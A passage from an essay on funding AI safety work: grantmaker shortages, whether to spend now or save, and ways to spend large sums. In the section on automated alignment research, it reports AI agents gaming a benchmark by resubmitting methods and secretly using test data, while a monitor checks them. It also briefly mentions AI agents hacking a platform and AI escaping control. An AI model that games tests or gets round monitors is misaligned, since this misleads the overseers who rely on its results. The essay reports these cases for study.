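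A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that some renewals take time because grantmakers help grantees with plans and hiring. The grantmaker argued that it would be better to count the people who could work on AI safety if someone funded them. Abramovitch objected that almost anyone could belong to that group, and that if a funder has more money than good projects, perhaps some grantmakers should go and run projects themselves.

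With 3,000 people in the field, the ratio would be 60 instead of 28, but neither number shows whether the next person should become a grantmaker. Suppose a new grantmaker handles $30 million a year, of which only 5% would otherwise have gone unspent. The extra $1.5 million would pay for nearly five people at Forethought's cost per person. The field would then gain much more than it lost by moving one researcher into grantmaking, provided those five people exist and are about as good as the researcher, which cannot be determined from the ratio.

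### The 1,500 applicants

Muehlhauser wrote in May that Coefficient had extended its deadline because too few people had applied. In June, a commenter posted the rejection email for the same roles, which said that more than 1,500 people had applied and only a fraction had advanced. The round was for ten or more jobs, so each had up to about 150 applicants.

Commenters saw this as proof that the shortage was imaginary, but many of the applicants may have been unsuitable. According to the email, the applicants who stood out had meaningful experience in AI safety, biosecurity or a related field, and proposed projects that showed good judgement about what to fund. Mendel recalled being the only candidate Coefficient was still considering for his job.

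It is harder to explain why Coefficient doesn't lower its hiring bar. If an unfilled job leaves $30 million idle for a year, someone whose grants did half as much good as a typical grantmaker's would still be worth hiring. Muehlhauser answered that new hires take up managers' time, which is also scarce. A commenter, Robi Rahman, replied that Coefficient should then hire more managers.

The real shortage may be of people experienced enough to manage new grantmakers. Muehlhauser said that Coefficient had hired several successful grantmakers straight from university, but could take on only so many before it needed more experienced people to manage them. Hazell agreed that senior people were much harder to find. He also thought an inexperienced grantmaker was riskier than an inexperienced researcher, because a busy manager can check a paper more easily than a judgement about a grant. He suspected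 that Coefficient had simply hired too slowly in the past.

Higher pay could help with the shortage. Coefficient Giving competes for some candidates with AI companies that could pay them millions of dollars a year. It doesn't plan to match those salaries, but in March it was considering more competitive pay. By Muehlhauser's figures, even an extra $1 million a year for a senior manager would be cheap if that person allowed Coefficient to hire two more grantmakers.

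### Trading rigour for speed

Buhl asked why Coefficient needed more grantmakers when it could instead investigate each grant less thoroughly. Hazell replied in June that, as far as he could tell, AI safety funders were already demanding less rigorous investigations than a year earlier.

The right amount of checking depends on how much harm a bad grant does. Suppose a grantmaker has 50 weeks and plenty of proposals. If they spend two weeks checking each grant, 90% of grants turn out well, compared with 80% if they spend one week.

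| | Two weeks each | One week each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grants made | 25 | 50 |
| Good grants | 22.5 | 40 |
| Bad grants | 2.5 | 10 |
| Net result if a bad grant only wastes money | 22.5 | 40 |
| Net result if a bad grant cancels one good grant | 20 | 30 |
| Net result if a bad grant cancels three good grants | 15 | 10 |

In this example, the faster grantmaker does better unless each bad grant cancels out more than about 2.3 good ones. A funder with money to spare should worry less about waste than about projects that do harm. One commenter thought Coefficient's past grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight and showed the need for care. More checking also takes up applicants' time, and a funder that answers slowly can lose them. Catherine Brewer told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI lab to start an organisation with Coefficient's money. Both had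 other job offers and would probably have taken them if Coefficient had been slower.

Coefficient Giving has since moved in the direction Buhl suggested. In March, Berger warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because creating new grantees takes so much staff time. That spring, two colleagues led a project to speed up grantmaking. By September, it had shortened both its investigations and its approvals, and in August alone it had committed about as much as in all of 2025. New hires can't explain most of a jump that large, so faster decisions and bigger grants probably did more.

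Coefficient still described staff time as the main thing preventing it from increasing its impact. This could well be true for small grants and new organisations, which need about as much attention as large grants. It is a much less convincing explanation for why billions of dollars might go unspent.

### What each side has to believe

Aaron Scher, another commenter on Muehlhauser's post, asked when it would ever be a bad time to hire grantmakers. He considered four possible situations:

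| | Little money | Plenty of money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Many strong applicants** | Grantmakers choose who gets the money. They matter, but a few may be enough. | Existing grantmakers can lower their bar and fund more people. More staff could help with the workload and avoid harmful projects. |
| **Few strong applicants** | Grantmakers should raise money or do direct work. | Grantmakers can try to create new projects, or stop hiring and do direct work. |

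Alexander's argument works best if there are many strong applicants and plenty of money, because part-time recommenders and shorter investigations could then distribute most of it with few extra full-time staff. Scher thought the real problem was a lack of strong applicants. Muehlhauser can accept this and still want more grantmakers, but only if active grantmaking works well enough to be worth their time. If active grantmaking doesn't work that well, Abramovitch's suggestion that grantmakers do direct work makes sense.

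Coefficient's staff have described both a shortage of good projects and a shortage of people to evaluate them. Favaloro found few excellent technical projects ready to fund when his team went looking, and Muehlhauser writes of important gaps for which Coefficient has received no good applications. But Hazell regularly saw proposals that might have met the bar wait too long or get rejected because nobody had time to evaluate them, and the hiring announcement refers to more promising opportunities than Coefficient can evaluate.

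These accounts can all be true, because the supply of applicants depends partly on what funders do. Favaloro wrote before the 2025 open call, and Coefficient made more than 200 technical grants that year. The call seems to have produced many projects that his team hadn't found by searching. This helps donors who want to spend quickly, because an open call can attract many applicants without a separate search for each founder. Prizes may need even fewer evaluators.

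The amount of money could change too. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. A commenter on a draft reported that Claude put the chance at 10%, but the commenter would have guessed higher. After a crash, funders would need fewer people to find new projects, but they would still need good judgement about which existing ones to save.

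Scher wanted much more evidence that active grantmaking works before considering such a job. Coefficient could supply some by publishing how many hours it spends on creating new organisations, including failed attempts, and how many of the new organisations still meet its bar when they first ask for more money. It could compare these organisations with groups that came through open calls. To find out whether it needs long investigations, it could have part-time recommenders spend a day judging each proposal in a random sample, then investigate the same proposals in full. If the two methods usually agreed, Coefficient could clear much of its queue without hiring anyone full-time.

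## The argument that short timelines cannot be acted on

A donor who expects transformative AI in three years has an obvious reason to spend quickly. The shortages of mentors, managers and grantmakers suggest that the donor can't. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Money left unspent when transformative AI arrives will do little to reduce its risks.
2. Until then, money reduces those risks only through people and projects able to use it.
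3. The number of such people and projects can't grow much in the time left.
4. So a donor with short timelines can't usefully spend much faster.

All three premises contain some truth, although the third is exaggerated. The bigger problem is that the conclusion doesn't follow from them, because a field that can't use all of a donor's money in three years may still be able to use far more of it than it does now.

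### Would the money still help later?

Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson of Forethought think donors shouldn't treat the arrival of transformative AI as a deadline. In the Forethought podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, they discuss the case for spending most philanthropic money during an "intelligence explosion", when AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. Investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times by then, and AI workers could fill the jobs that organisations now struggle to hire for.

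Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* reports MacAskill's draft estimate that a large donor might give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks the share should be 30% to 50%.

A rough test for the donor is whether:

R × p × u > 1

Here R is the factor by which the savings will grow, p is the chance that the donor will still be able to use them to reduce the risks, and u is how much good a dollar spent later would do compared with one spent today. If savings grow tenfold and p is one half, waiting is better as long as a dollar spent later does more than a fifth as much good as one spent today.

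Manifund expects a later dollar to do much less than that. Most other donors who believe in transformative AI already own AI shares, so their money would grow just as fast. In Manifund's example, a donor with $1 billion could provide half of this year's philanthropic funding. If the donor waits for a tenfold return, they will have $10 billion to give. But the $100 billion a year that other donors may eventually give will also have grown to $1 trillion, so the donor's money will be about 1% of the total.

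That example uses the top estimate for giving to all causes. The middle estimate for AI safety alone is $4.7 billion a year. After a tenfold rise, other donors would be giving $47 billion, and the donor's $10 billion would be about 18% of the total. Manifund's point still holds, because that share is much less than half.

But the example also assumes that a donor's impact depends on their share of the funding. This makes sense if donors are competing for a limited number of good projects. If AI workers could turn almost any amount of money into useful safety research, other donors' wealth would matter much less. MacAskill suggests this could fail because learning to do philanthropy well on a large scale may require trying things in the real world, one after another, which extra thinking would not speed up.

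A more moderate reason to save is that the most important work may happen just before or during the transition. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* mentions, with some suspicion, the view that most relevant safety work will happen at "crunch time" and that today's work is marginal. Whether today's work is marginal depends on how the work of human and AI researchers combines. If AI adds a huge amount of research to what people do, a few extra people now make little difference, but if experienced people make AI researchers more productive, training twice as many people now could nearly double what the field gets from AI later.

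Donors who save money for a crisis also need someone to spend it on. In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, helped investigate the incident independently. A donor with an emergency reserve couldn't have trained an investigator in the following week. Funding groups like Redwood earlier makes such a reserve more useful.

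Money might also matter after the transition. In a 2025 comment on *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, Caleb Maresca worried that AI could replace almost all human labour, so that people's wealth afterwards would depend mostly on how much they had before. That is a reason to own capital, but it doesn't follow that capital would make AI safer, and money may not help if an AI system has already escaped human control.

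The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers saving money for the intelligence explosion a serious mistake. Carol N (2026) posted Manifund's article on the forum, where a commenter quoted his reasoning that by then people will have died or lost, or "we will be winning and funding will be abundant". Carol N replied that MacAskill and Mowshowitz want different things from the money. MacAskill thinks the futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in value, so reaching one of the best could matter more than preventing extinction. A donor who agrees with him may find many uses for money spent late. A donor who mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe when powerful AI first appears should accept the first premise for most of their money and keep some for a crisis.

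### Can a donor buy capacity?

The second premise is broadly right, but spending can still grow faster than headcount. Coefficient Giving now encourages some grantees to ask for more computing power, which a team can use without hiring many more people.

Money can also buy the people and systems that make later spending possible. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, has spent months looking for obstacles to rapid growth. Its recipients need mobile phones to receive the money. According to Pollard, the charity therefore raised investment this year for a supply chain that can deliver many more phones, at about $15 each, before the expected donations arrive.

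Hiring managers and mentors is harder than buying phones, but a funder can recruit some of them from other fields. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 449* advertises for a chief operating officer to help Longview Philanthropy grow from 35 to 70 employees. Applicants need experience of expanding an organisation of that size, but they don't need a background in AI safety or philanthropy.

Training researchers can also produce a net gain in research within three years. Suppose an experienced researcher stops doing research for a year to train five newcomers. Each newcomer then does half as much research as the experienced researcher used to, and the experienced researcher spends half of each week supervising them.

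| | Research without training | Research with training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Year 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Year 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Year 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 3 | 6 |

The training takes 18 months to make up for the research it displaces, and it doubles the total research done over three years. This assumes that funders can pay the newcomers and that the newcomers wouldn't have worked on AI safety without the training. If transformative AI arrives after a year, the field will have lost a year of good research and gained nothing from the training.

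The newcomers probably won't be ready to train others within those three years, so the donor gets one round of growth from them. Continued rapid growth would also require experienced people from outside the field or AI tools that make existing staff more productive.

### What fast growth adds up to

Suppose the field can use $1 billion well in the first year and its capacity then grows by 50% a year. Over three years it can use:

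$1 billion + $1.5 billion + $2.25 billion = $4.75 billion

Over ten years the total is about $113 billion, or 24 times as much. More generally, if capacity starts at C and grows at a yearly rate g, the total over n years is C × ((1 + g)ⁿ − 1) / g.

| Yearly growth in capacity | Total over 3 years | Total over 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $3 billion | $10 billion |
| 25% | $3.8 billion | $33 billion |
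| 50% | $4.75 billion | $113 billion |
| 100% | $7 billion | $1,023 billion |

This is the strongest argument for the third premise. Growth of 50% a year is very fast for a research field, but over three years it would let the field use only $1.75 billion more than it could have without growing. A donor with $20 billion to spend in three years would still have most of the money left.

Over three years, however, the starting level matters more than the growth rate. Doubling the starting level to $2 billion adds $4.75 billion, while doubling the growth rate to 100% adds only $2.25 billion. Over ten years, the higher growth rate adds far more. So a donor with short timelines should first look for existing capacity, such as good organisations with unfilled jobs or unread proposals. Long training programmes make more sense for donors who expect more time.

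Recent spending suggests the field had a lot of spare capacity. Coefficient's commitments in technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding rose by 109% in 2025, and will rise by at least 185% in 2026 if it reaches $1 billion. The main funders together expect to give about three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. Even without any new donors, 50% growth was far too low a figure for these two years.

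But commitments can rise faster than grantees' spending. Coefficient has been making bigger grants. Most of the grants over $20 million that it has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from this year, and some of them last two or three years. Suppose the average dollar committed in 2025 was spread over one year of work, and the average dollar committed in 2026 is spread over two. Coefficient's $1 billion would then fund $500 million of work a year, only 42% more than in 2025.

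Some of the growth is also hard to repeat. Coefficient raised its giving partly by speeding up approvals, and it can't remove the same delays twice. If the main funders tripled their giving again, it would rise from $1.6 billion to $4.8 billion, and another tripling would take it past $14 billion. At that point they would probably run short of experienced people, however quickly they approved grants.

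The quality of the new grants is also uncertain. Coefficient says it puts impact ahead of the amount it gives out and expects to keep turning down many good proposals, but it has published no comparison of its 2026 grants with earlier ones. The growth shows that organisations will accept much more money, but is weaker evidence that they can use it well.

### A model of the backlog

In July 2026, the forum user PierreChuzeville tried to estimate how much of the expected AI wealth would reach AI safety and how much the field could use (*AI safety philanthropic capital*, 2026). The model starts with the donors' assets, then estimates how much they can sell, what share they will pay out and what share of that will go to AI safety under a strict definition.

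In the base case, AI safety funding jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and stays roughly flat until 2035. The field can responsibly use only $0.92 billion in 2028. Its capacity grows about 49% a year from then, catching up with funding in 2033 and reaching $14.86 billion in 2035. By the end of 2032, about $20 billion of the $34 billion available since 2028 has gone unused. PierreChuzeville suggests that donors could hold this money back, pay it out in stages or use it to build capacity.

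PierreChuzeville calls this a scenario rather than a forecast, and invites criticism. Several of its inputs already look wrong:

| | Model | Reported figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI safety funding in 2025 | $0.22 billion | $0.35 billion from Coefficient alone |
| AI safety funding in 2027 | $0.41 billion | Over $1 billion expected from Coefficient alone in 2026 |
| Anthropic founders' pledged wealth | $78 billion | $112 billion at the offer price |
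| Anthropic employees' pledged wealth | $11 billion | $66 billion at the offer price, with the company's match |
| OpenAI Foundation's yearly giving to AI safety | $3.17 billion from 2028 | $0.25 billion expected in 2026 |

Definitions explain part of the gap in the first two rows. Coefficient's figures include security and fieldbuilding, some of which a strict definition might leave out. The model's main result also counts only two sources, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders, so it probably leaves out most of Coefficient's money. But these differences don't make the estimate of what the field can use plausible, because Coefficient alone expects to commit more in 2026 than the whole field could absorb in 2028 under the model.

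The Anthropic money may also arrive before 2028, when the model assumes both of its funding sources become available. Anthropic listed in November 2026. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, and the remaining lockups end during 2027 (Dina 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). The main result leaves out employees, who can move most of their money first.

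The founders' date is less of a problem for the model, because someone who becomes free to sell in November 2027 may well make their first large grants in 2028 anyway. If the founders' contribution grew in proportion to their wealth, the yearly total would rise from $6.84 billion to about $8.4 billion. But the model also assumes the OpenAI Foundation will give AI safety three times as much each year as it plans to give to all causes in 2026. If that assumption is too optimistic, the total could easily be lower than $6.84 billion.

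Correcting the starting capacity would cut the peak backlog from $20 billion to about $8 billion, and the field would catch up in 2031. This assumes that the field can use all of the $1.6 billion that the main funders expect to give in 2026, that its capacity grows by 50% a year, and that existing funders keep giving $1.6 billion a year on top of the model's $6.84 billion. The field could then use $3.6 billion in 2028, $5.4 billion in 2029 and $8.1 billion in 2030.

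This may be too generous, because some of the 2026 money is for later years. Starting both capacity and existing giving at $0.8 billion a year produces a backlog of nearly $16 billion, and the field doesn't catch up until 2032. A backlog appears either way, but its size depends heavily on how much of current spending is for current work.

Under the more generous assumptions, donors would have $16.9 billion available in 2028 and 2029 combined, and the field could use $9 billion of it. If transformative AI arrived at the end of 2029, almost half of the money would be unspent, but the field would have spent about $4.5 billion a year, nearly three times what the main funders expect to give in 2026. The third premise is therefore a good reason to doubt that donors can spend everything in time, but not that they can spend much faster.

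### Why the bar should fall

How much money the field can use also depends on the funding bar. The argument assumes a fixed bar, but its first premise implies that the bar should fall. If leftover money will do almost nothing to make AI safer, a project doesn't need to achieve much to be worth funding.

The hypothetical funder described earlier could spend $10 million a year on projects that produced 61 points of good. It expected each million dollars saved to buy 3 points eventually, if it got the chance to use the savings. Suppose it finds another $10 million of projects that produce only 0.5 points per million. If it has a 50% chance of using its savings, each million saved is worth an expected 1.5 points, so it should turn the projects down. If that chance falls to 10%, the expected value of saving drops to 0.3 points per million, and it should fund them.

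Funding the extra projects would raise the yearly total from 61 points to 66 but cut the average nearly in half, from 6.1 points per million dollars to 3.3. The extra $10 million would do 5 points of good, compared with an expected 3 points if the funder saved it. Low average quality is therefore no reason to hold back. A critic would have to show that the extra projects would do less good than the savings.

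The possibility that new money does harm is a much better objection. Suppose a fifth of it goes to projects that damage the field or make AI more dangerous, and the rest does 0.5 points of good per million as before. If the bad projects do 2 points of harm per million, they cancel out all the good. The same harm would hardly matter if the other projects did 10 points of good per million. A funder that lowers its bar therefore needs to screen more carefully for harm.

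If a new project hires a researcher away from more useful work, the field is worse off even if the money was free, and this loss doesn't show up in the project itself. Short timelines reduce the value of a saved dollar but not of a good researcher's next year. When judging the project, the funder should therefore subtract the value of what the new staff would otherwise have done.

Grantmakers' time is also scarce, so Coefficient can reasonably turn down a small project that is worth funding but not worth the time to investigate. This reason is weaker for a larger grant to a group it already knows. Muehlhauser described refusing extra money to groups whose plans would do good but fall below the funding bar. That is sensible if Coefficient has a much better use for the money later, but this becomes harder to believe as it grows more confident in short timelines and expects more money from other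 donors.

But most of Coefficient's AI teams hedge across different arrival dates, so they have reason to keep a higher funding bar than a donor who is sure AI will arrive within three years.

### Giving early or keeping a reserve

If a backlog of unspent money is coming, donors who give before it arrives can build the groups that will later put it to use. Suppose a donor spends $1 million this year on five new groups, and one of them grows enough to use $10 million a year well by 2028. If other donors then have billions that they can't find good uses for, the $1 million has created a use for $10 million a year of their money. If the donor had saved the $1 million until 2028, it would have joined the backlog.

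Coefficient is partly following this strategy. It expects a wave of new money, though it is unsure how much or when, and wants more organisations to be ready. In September it launched Project Tailwind to find and fund people who could start ambitious AI safety projects. It is especially interested in staff at leading AI companies, many of whom it thinks could do more good by starting their own projects.

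Manifund adds that early giving teaches donors what works. A new organisation needs time to decide what to do and to earn trust, and its funders need to see some results before they can choose better. Manifund doubts that donors do well when they jump from small sums to huge ones. The argument is plausible, but Manifund runs a grant platform, and one of its suggestions is to give $100 million to its own regranting programme.

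MacAskill accepts some of this. According to Manifund, he thinks the best gifts will often be ones that let donors give more, faster and more effectively at the crucial time. Manifund replies that ordinary grants do much the same thing, because they help organisations grow and donors learn. This is largely true of grants to a new research group that can expand later, but much less true of grants for a one-off report or event.

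The strongest practical reason for a reserve is that the expected donations may not come. The Anthropic founders can still change their minds, and a fall in AI shares would shrink everyone's pledges at once. A group of ten people costs about $3.2 million a year at Forethought's figure. If the donor who started it has spent everything and nobody else steps in, the group may close just as its staff become useful. So an early donor should keep enough to renew its best new grantees for a year or two, ideally in assets that won't crash along with AI shares.

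A second reserve could pay for AI labour or an emergency response. Its value depends on having trustworthy AI systems to use and people who know what to ask of them, and neither is certain. Forethought also lists the risk that spending too much now will attract grifters or distort the field.

Holding money for years is risky because donors' values may change. MacAskill and Davidson discuss guarding against this by irrevocably giving the money to an independent foundation with a binding constitution. That would stop a donor from later spending the money on luxuries, but it would also make mistakes in the constitution harder to correct.

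They think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. That seems right, because someone with $50,000 to give won't exhaust the supply of good projects, and probably can't buy enough AI labour later to change much.

Mathematical models don't settle how much money a large donor should keep. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* typically recommends spending 5% to 35% a year this decade, with the fastest spending if timelines are short and safety is hard. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* assumes that leftover money keeps some value after AGI.

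Even Manifund's 30% to 50% would leave a large donor with at least half of the money at the end of 2029. That is a sensible hedge for someone who thinks AI might arrive in 2028 or 2040. A donor who is confident that it will arrive before 2030, and who doubts that money will help afterwards, should aim to give away considerably more. The money they keep will be most useful if they decide in advance which events would make them spend it, such as a serious AI accident or the first AI systems that can do safety research reliably. If they wait until an emergency to start a grant process that takes three months, the money may arrive too late.

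## Ways to spend large sums with few additional people

A donor who wants to give away most of a fortune before 2030 needs projects that can use a lot of money without waiting for new mentors, managers and grantmakers. The donor can compare projects by what evidence there is that each one works, and by how much money it can use per hour of time from grantmakers, senior researchers and experienced managers, who are scarce.

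Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team provides a baseline for the first question. Three grant investigators gave away about $157 million in 2025. If each worked 2,000 hours, that is about $26,000 per investigator hour. A donor could exceed that rate by sending $1 billion to the first applicant, so the second question matters at least as much.

### Very large grants to one team

The simplest way to give away more money per hour of staff time is to make bigger grants. Resolution, a nonprofit that does alignment research (work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend), started in June 2026 and announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving in July. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, it took six weeks to get from the first conversation to a confirmed grant. Even if three Coefficient staff had worked on nothing else for those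 six weeks, they would have given away about $222,000 per hour of staff time, more than eight times the technical team's average.

Only $108 million of the grant is guaranteed. The other $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring progress and computing needs, so Coefficient can keep up to a third of the money if the team can't grow. This is a sensible way to fund a group whose absorptive capacity is still unknown. But meeting a hiring target would only show that Resolution can spend the money, and its research could still be poor.

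The grant saves grantmakers' time, but the work it funds still requires many researchers. At Forethought's cost per person, $108 million pays for about 340 person-years, or 114 people for three years. The real number will be lower, because Resolution pays well above nonprofit and academic norms and will spend heavily on computing. Still, if most of its researchers come from other safety groups, the field will gain much less than one would expect from the size of the grant.

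The Resolution grant is also a very concentrated bet. The same money would have paid for about 200 average-sized technical grants, and Resolution had no results when it received the grant. Coefficient had better evidence for its large renewal of Epoch AI, which it had already funded for four years. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) puts the Resolution grant at around four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it launched as a nonprofit. OpenAI's history shows that a new organisation can end up far from its funders' original plan.

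### Computing power and automated research

Part of Resolution's money will pay for AI systems that help with the research. If AI agents could do most of the work, a small team could usefully spend much more money.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried this on ten problems that existing benchmarks can measure. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and obeying harmful requests in disguise. For each problem, the experiment worked like this:

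1. Four AI agents surveyed the research literature.
2. Five more agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, each proposed a training method and described it in writing before seeing any results.
3. An AI monitor checked the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's behaviour.
4. Each agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could see one another's scores before trying again, for up to 48 hours.

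A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. For example, a method that raised a model from 40% to 70% closed half the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method that closed half the gap on one benchmark and none on another scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general tasks.

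The best methods reduced all ten problems. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven problems for which experienced human researchers suggested ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is uneven. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

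An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, plus the cost of the chips for training, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours.

This helps research but is less useful to a donor with too much money. $10 million would pay for more than 10,000 of these searches at $960 each, and nobody has 10,000 alignment problems with reliable benchmarks. Larger models would cost more, but people would still have to decide what to measure, build the benchmarks and check that a higher score reflects safer behaviour. Funding more benchmarks may therefore be the best way to allow more spending on agents.

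Checking matters because Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, and others secretly used benchmark data. The true rate may be higher, since the monitors may have missed some cheating.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a more serious objection, that much alignment research involves vague tasks that people struggle to supervise. Even if AIs doing this research never sabotage it, they could make systematic errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. Developers would then be confident that an unsafe system was safe. The August experiment can't resolve this objection, because it used problems chosen for their measurable outcomes.

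### Using AI to choose grants

AI could also save grantmakers' time by judging applications. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge AI safety research proposals by measuring how often they chose the proposal that experienced researchers preferred in 92 pairs. The researchers discussed their disagreements before finalising their scores, and the benchmark used judgements they were highly confident in.

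Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would make the same choice about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 did so 60% of the time, and random guessing would do so 50% of the time. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about ten percentage points either way, so the model may be barely better than chance.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* thought that neither the researchers nor the model had a fair chance. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while the model did little reasoning and apparently couldn't search the web. The experts may also be wrong about which research will succeed, and a model that disagreed with them for good reasons would lose marks.

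How much a funder would lose by relying on a model depends on the quality of the weaker proposals. Suppose it chooses between 100 pairs, and the experts' favourite really is the better one:

| | Coin | Model (60%) | Expert (77%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better proposal is worth 2, weaker one is worth 1 | 150 | 160 | 177 |
| Better proposal is worth 2, weaker one does 2 of harm | 0 | 40 | 108 |

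The model achieves 90% of the expert's result with almost no staff time if every proposal is at least decent, although flipping a coin does nearly as well. If some proposals are harmful, the model achieves only 37% of the expert's result. So funders shouldn't let today's models make the final choice on risky proposals, such as a political campaign or research that could make AI more capable.

A grantmaker in a hurry could also easily mistake a well-written AI application for a promising project. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), six models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals based on literature up to 2025, and experts compared some of them with human papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success.

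AI is more useful for sorting applications than for ranking them. For example, it can reject those that are off topic and flag missing information in the rest. A funder should still have someone read a random sample of the rejected applications to check for mistakes.

### Political advocacy and media

Advertising and political campaigns can use far more money than research can, while needing relatively few AI safety specialists. The blog The Counterfactual argues that they could spend billions immediately because the necessary firms already exist. Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign cost $1.1 billion, and a 30-second Super Bowl advertisement costs $10 million. The AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the Center for AI Safety's political arm spent $310,000.

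Funding a film doesn't guarantee it an audience, though. *The AI Doc*, a documentary about AI risk, made $713,480 in US cinemas, or about 64,000 tickets. *The Social Dilemma*, a film about social media, reached 100 million households because Netflix promoted it to its subscribers. A donor might therefore do better to secure distribution before paying for a film. Donors could also fund journalism. Semafor reported that a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement would spend $10 million on it (Tani 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*).

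US law restricts which money can fund election campaigns. Money that donors have already given to charity can't be used, which rules out much of the pledged Anthropic wealth. Super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, can't accept money from foreign nationals or federal contractors, so a Swiss funder such as Macroscopic can't finance them. Some donors add their own restrictions. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, which campaigns for AI safeguards, on terms that kept the money out of the midterm elections.

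The November 2026 midterms showed that politics can absorb large sums quickly, but that the money can achieve little. Crypto and AI companies spent $250 million. By the morning after the vote, news organisations had called twelve of the competitive races the companies had entered, and the side they backed had lost nine. White (2026) calculated in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the companies had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those twelve races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

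These results don't prove that the money had no effect. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost. But Democrats did well nationally and won control of Congress, and many of those Republicans might have lost by more without the money. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also points to voters' anger about data centres, which the industry's advertising had to overcome.

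Even a successful campaign may not change policy. Leading the Future, the AI industry's best-known super PAC, spent $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but Lasher later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, also report that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a $25 million donation to the group after backlash from OpenAI staff.

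AI safety groups have an easier case to make, because most voters already want AI regulation. But voters may not care much about it. In a Yale poll from spring 2026, only 24% treated AI as an important issue, compared with 84% for the cost of living. Advertising might raise AI's figure, but Hashim and Irwin attribute part of the later change in mood to accidents involving rogue AI, which were unrelated to donor spending.

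Safety donors could suffer a backlash too. Many of them got rich from AI companies, so opponents can portray their campaigns as one group of AI billionaires fighting another. Large donations to one party could also make AI safety a partisan issue, and the other party might repeal any new laws when it returned to power. Because a badly chosen political campaign can make later ones harder, while a bad research grant mostly wastes money, donors should spend much more time choosing a political strategy than the size of the sums alone would justify.

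### Prizes

A prize lets a funder pay for a result without choosing who should produce it. The Ansari X Prize, announced in 1996, offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a three-person craft into space twice within two weeks. Twenty-six teams from seven countries entered and together spent more than $100 million. SpaceShipOne won in 2004, and Richard Branson licensed its technology for Virgin Galactic.

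Supporters of prizes like the fact that other people spent ten times as much as the organisers, but for AI safety this is only partly an advantage. A donor with plenty of money and a shortage of researchers doesn't want 26 teams to compete for a single payment, because 25 of them will use up skilled people's time and receive nothing. Even the winner's backer, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, didn't enter for the prize money alone, since he spent more than $20 million on SpaceShipOne, and few researchers could afford to do the same.

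Prizes can go unclaimed. In 2007, the Google Lunar X Prize offered $20 million to the first private team to land a robot on the Moon, move it 500 metres and send back video. It expired in 2018 without a winner. An unclaimed prize costs the donor little money, but it can take up years that a donor who expects advanced AI soon doesn't have.

Some prizes work faster. In 2004, DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million for a self-driving car that could complete a 142-mile desert course. No car finished, and the agency doubled the prize. Five vehicles finished a similar course the following year. Several of the engineers later helped build Google's self-driving cars.

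It is much harder to write a rule that only a safe AI system could satisfy than to check whether a car has crossed the finish line. A prize for reducing deception on a benchmark would encourage people to train models for the benchmark, as some of the AI agents did. A funder could make this harder by keeping a second set of tests secret, as Chen and colleagues did, but couldn't specify a test for dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Prizes suit narrower tasks, such as breaking a security system or reproducing an important result.

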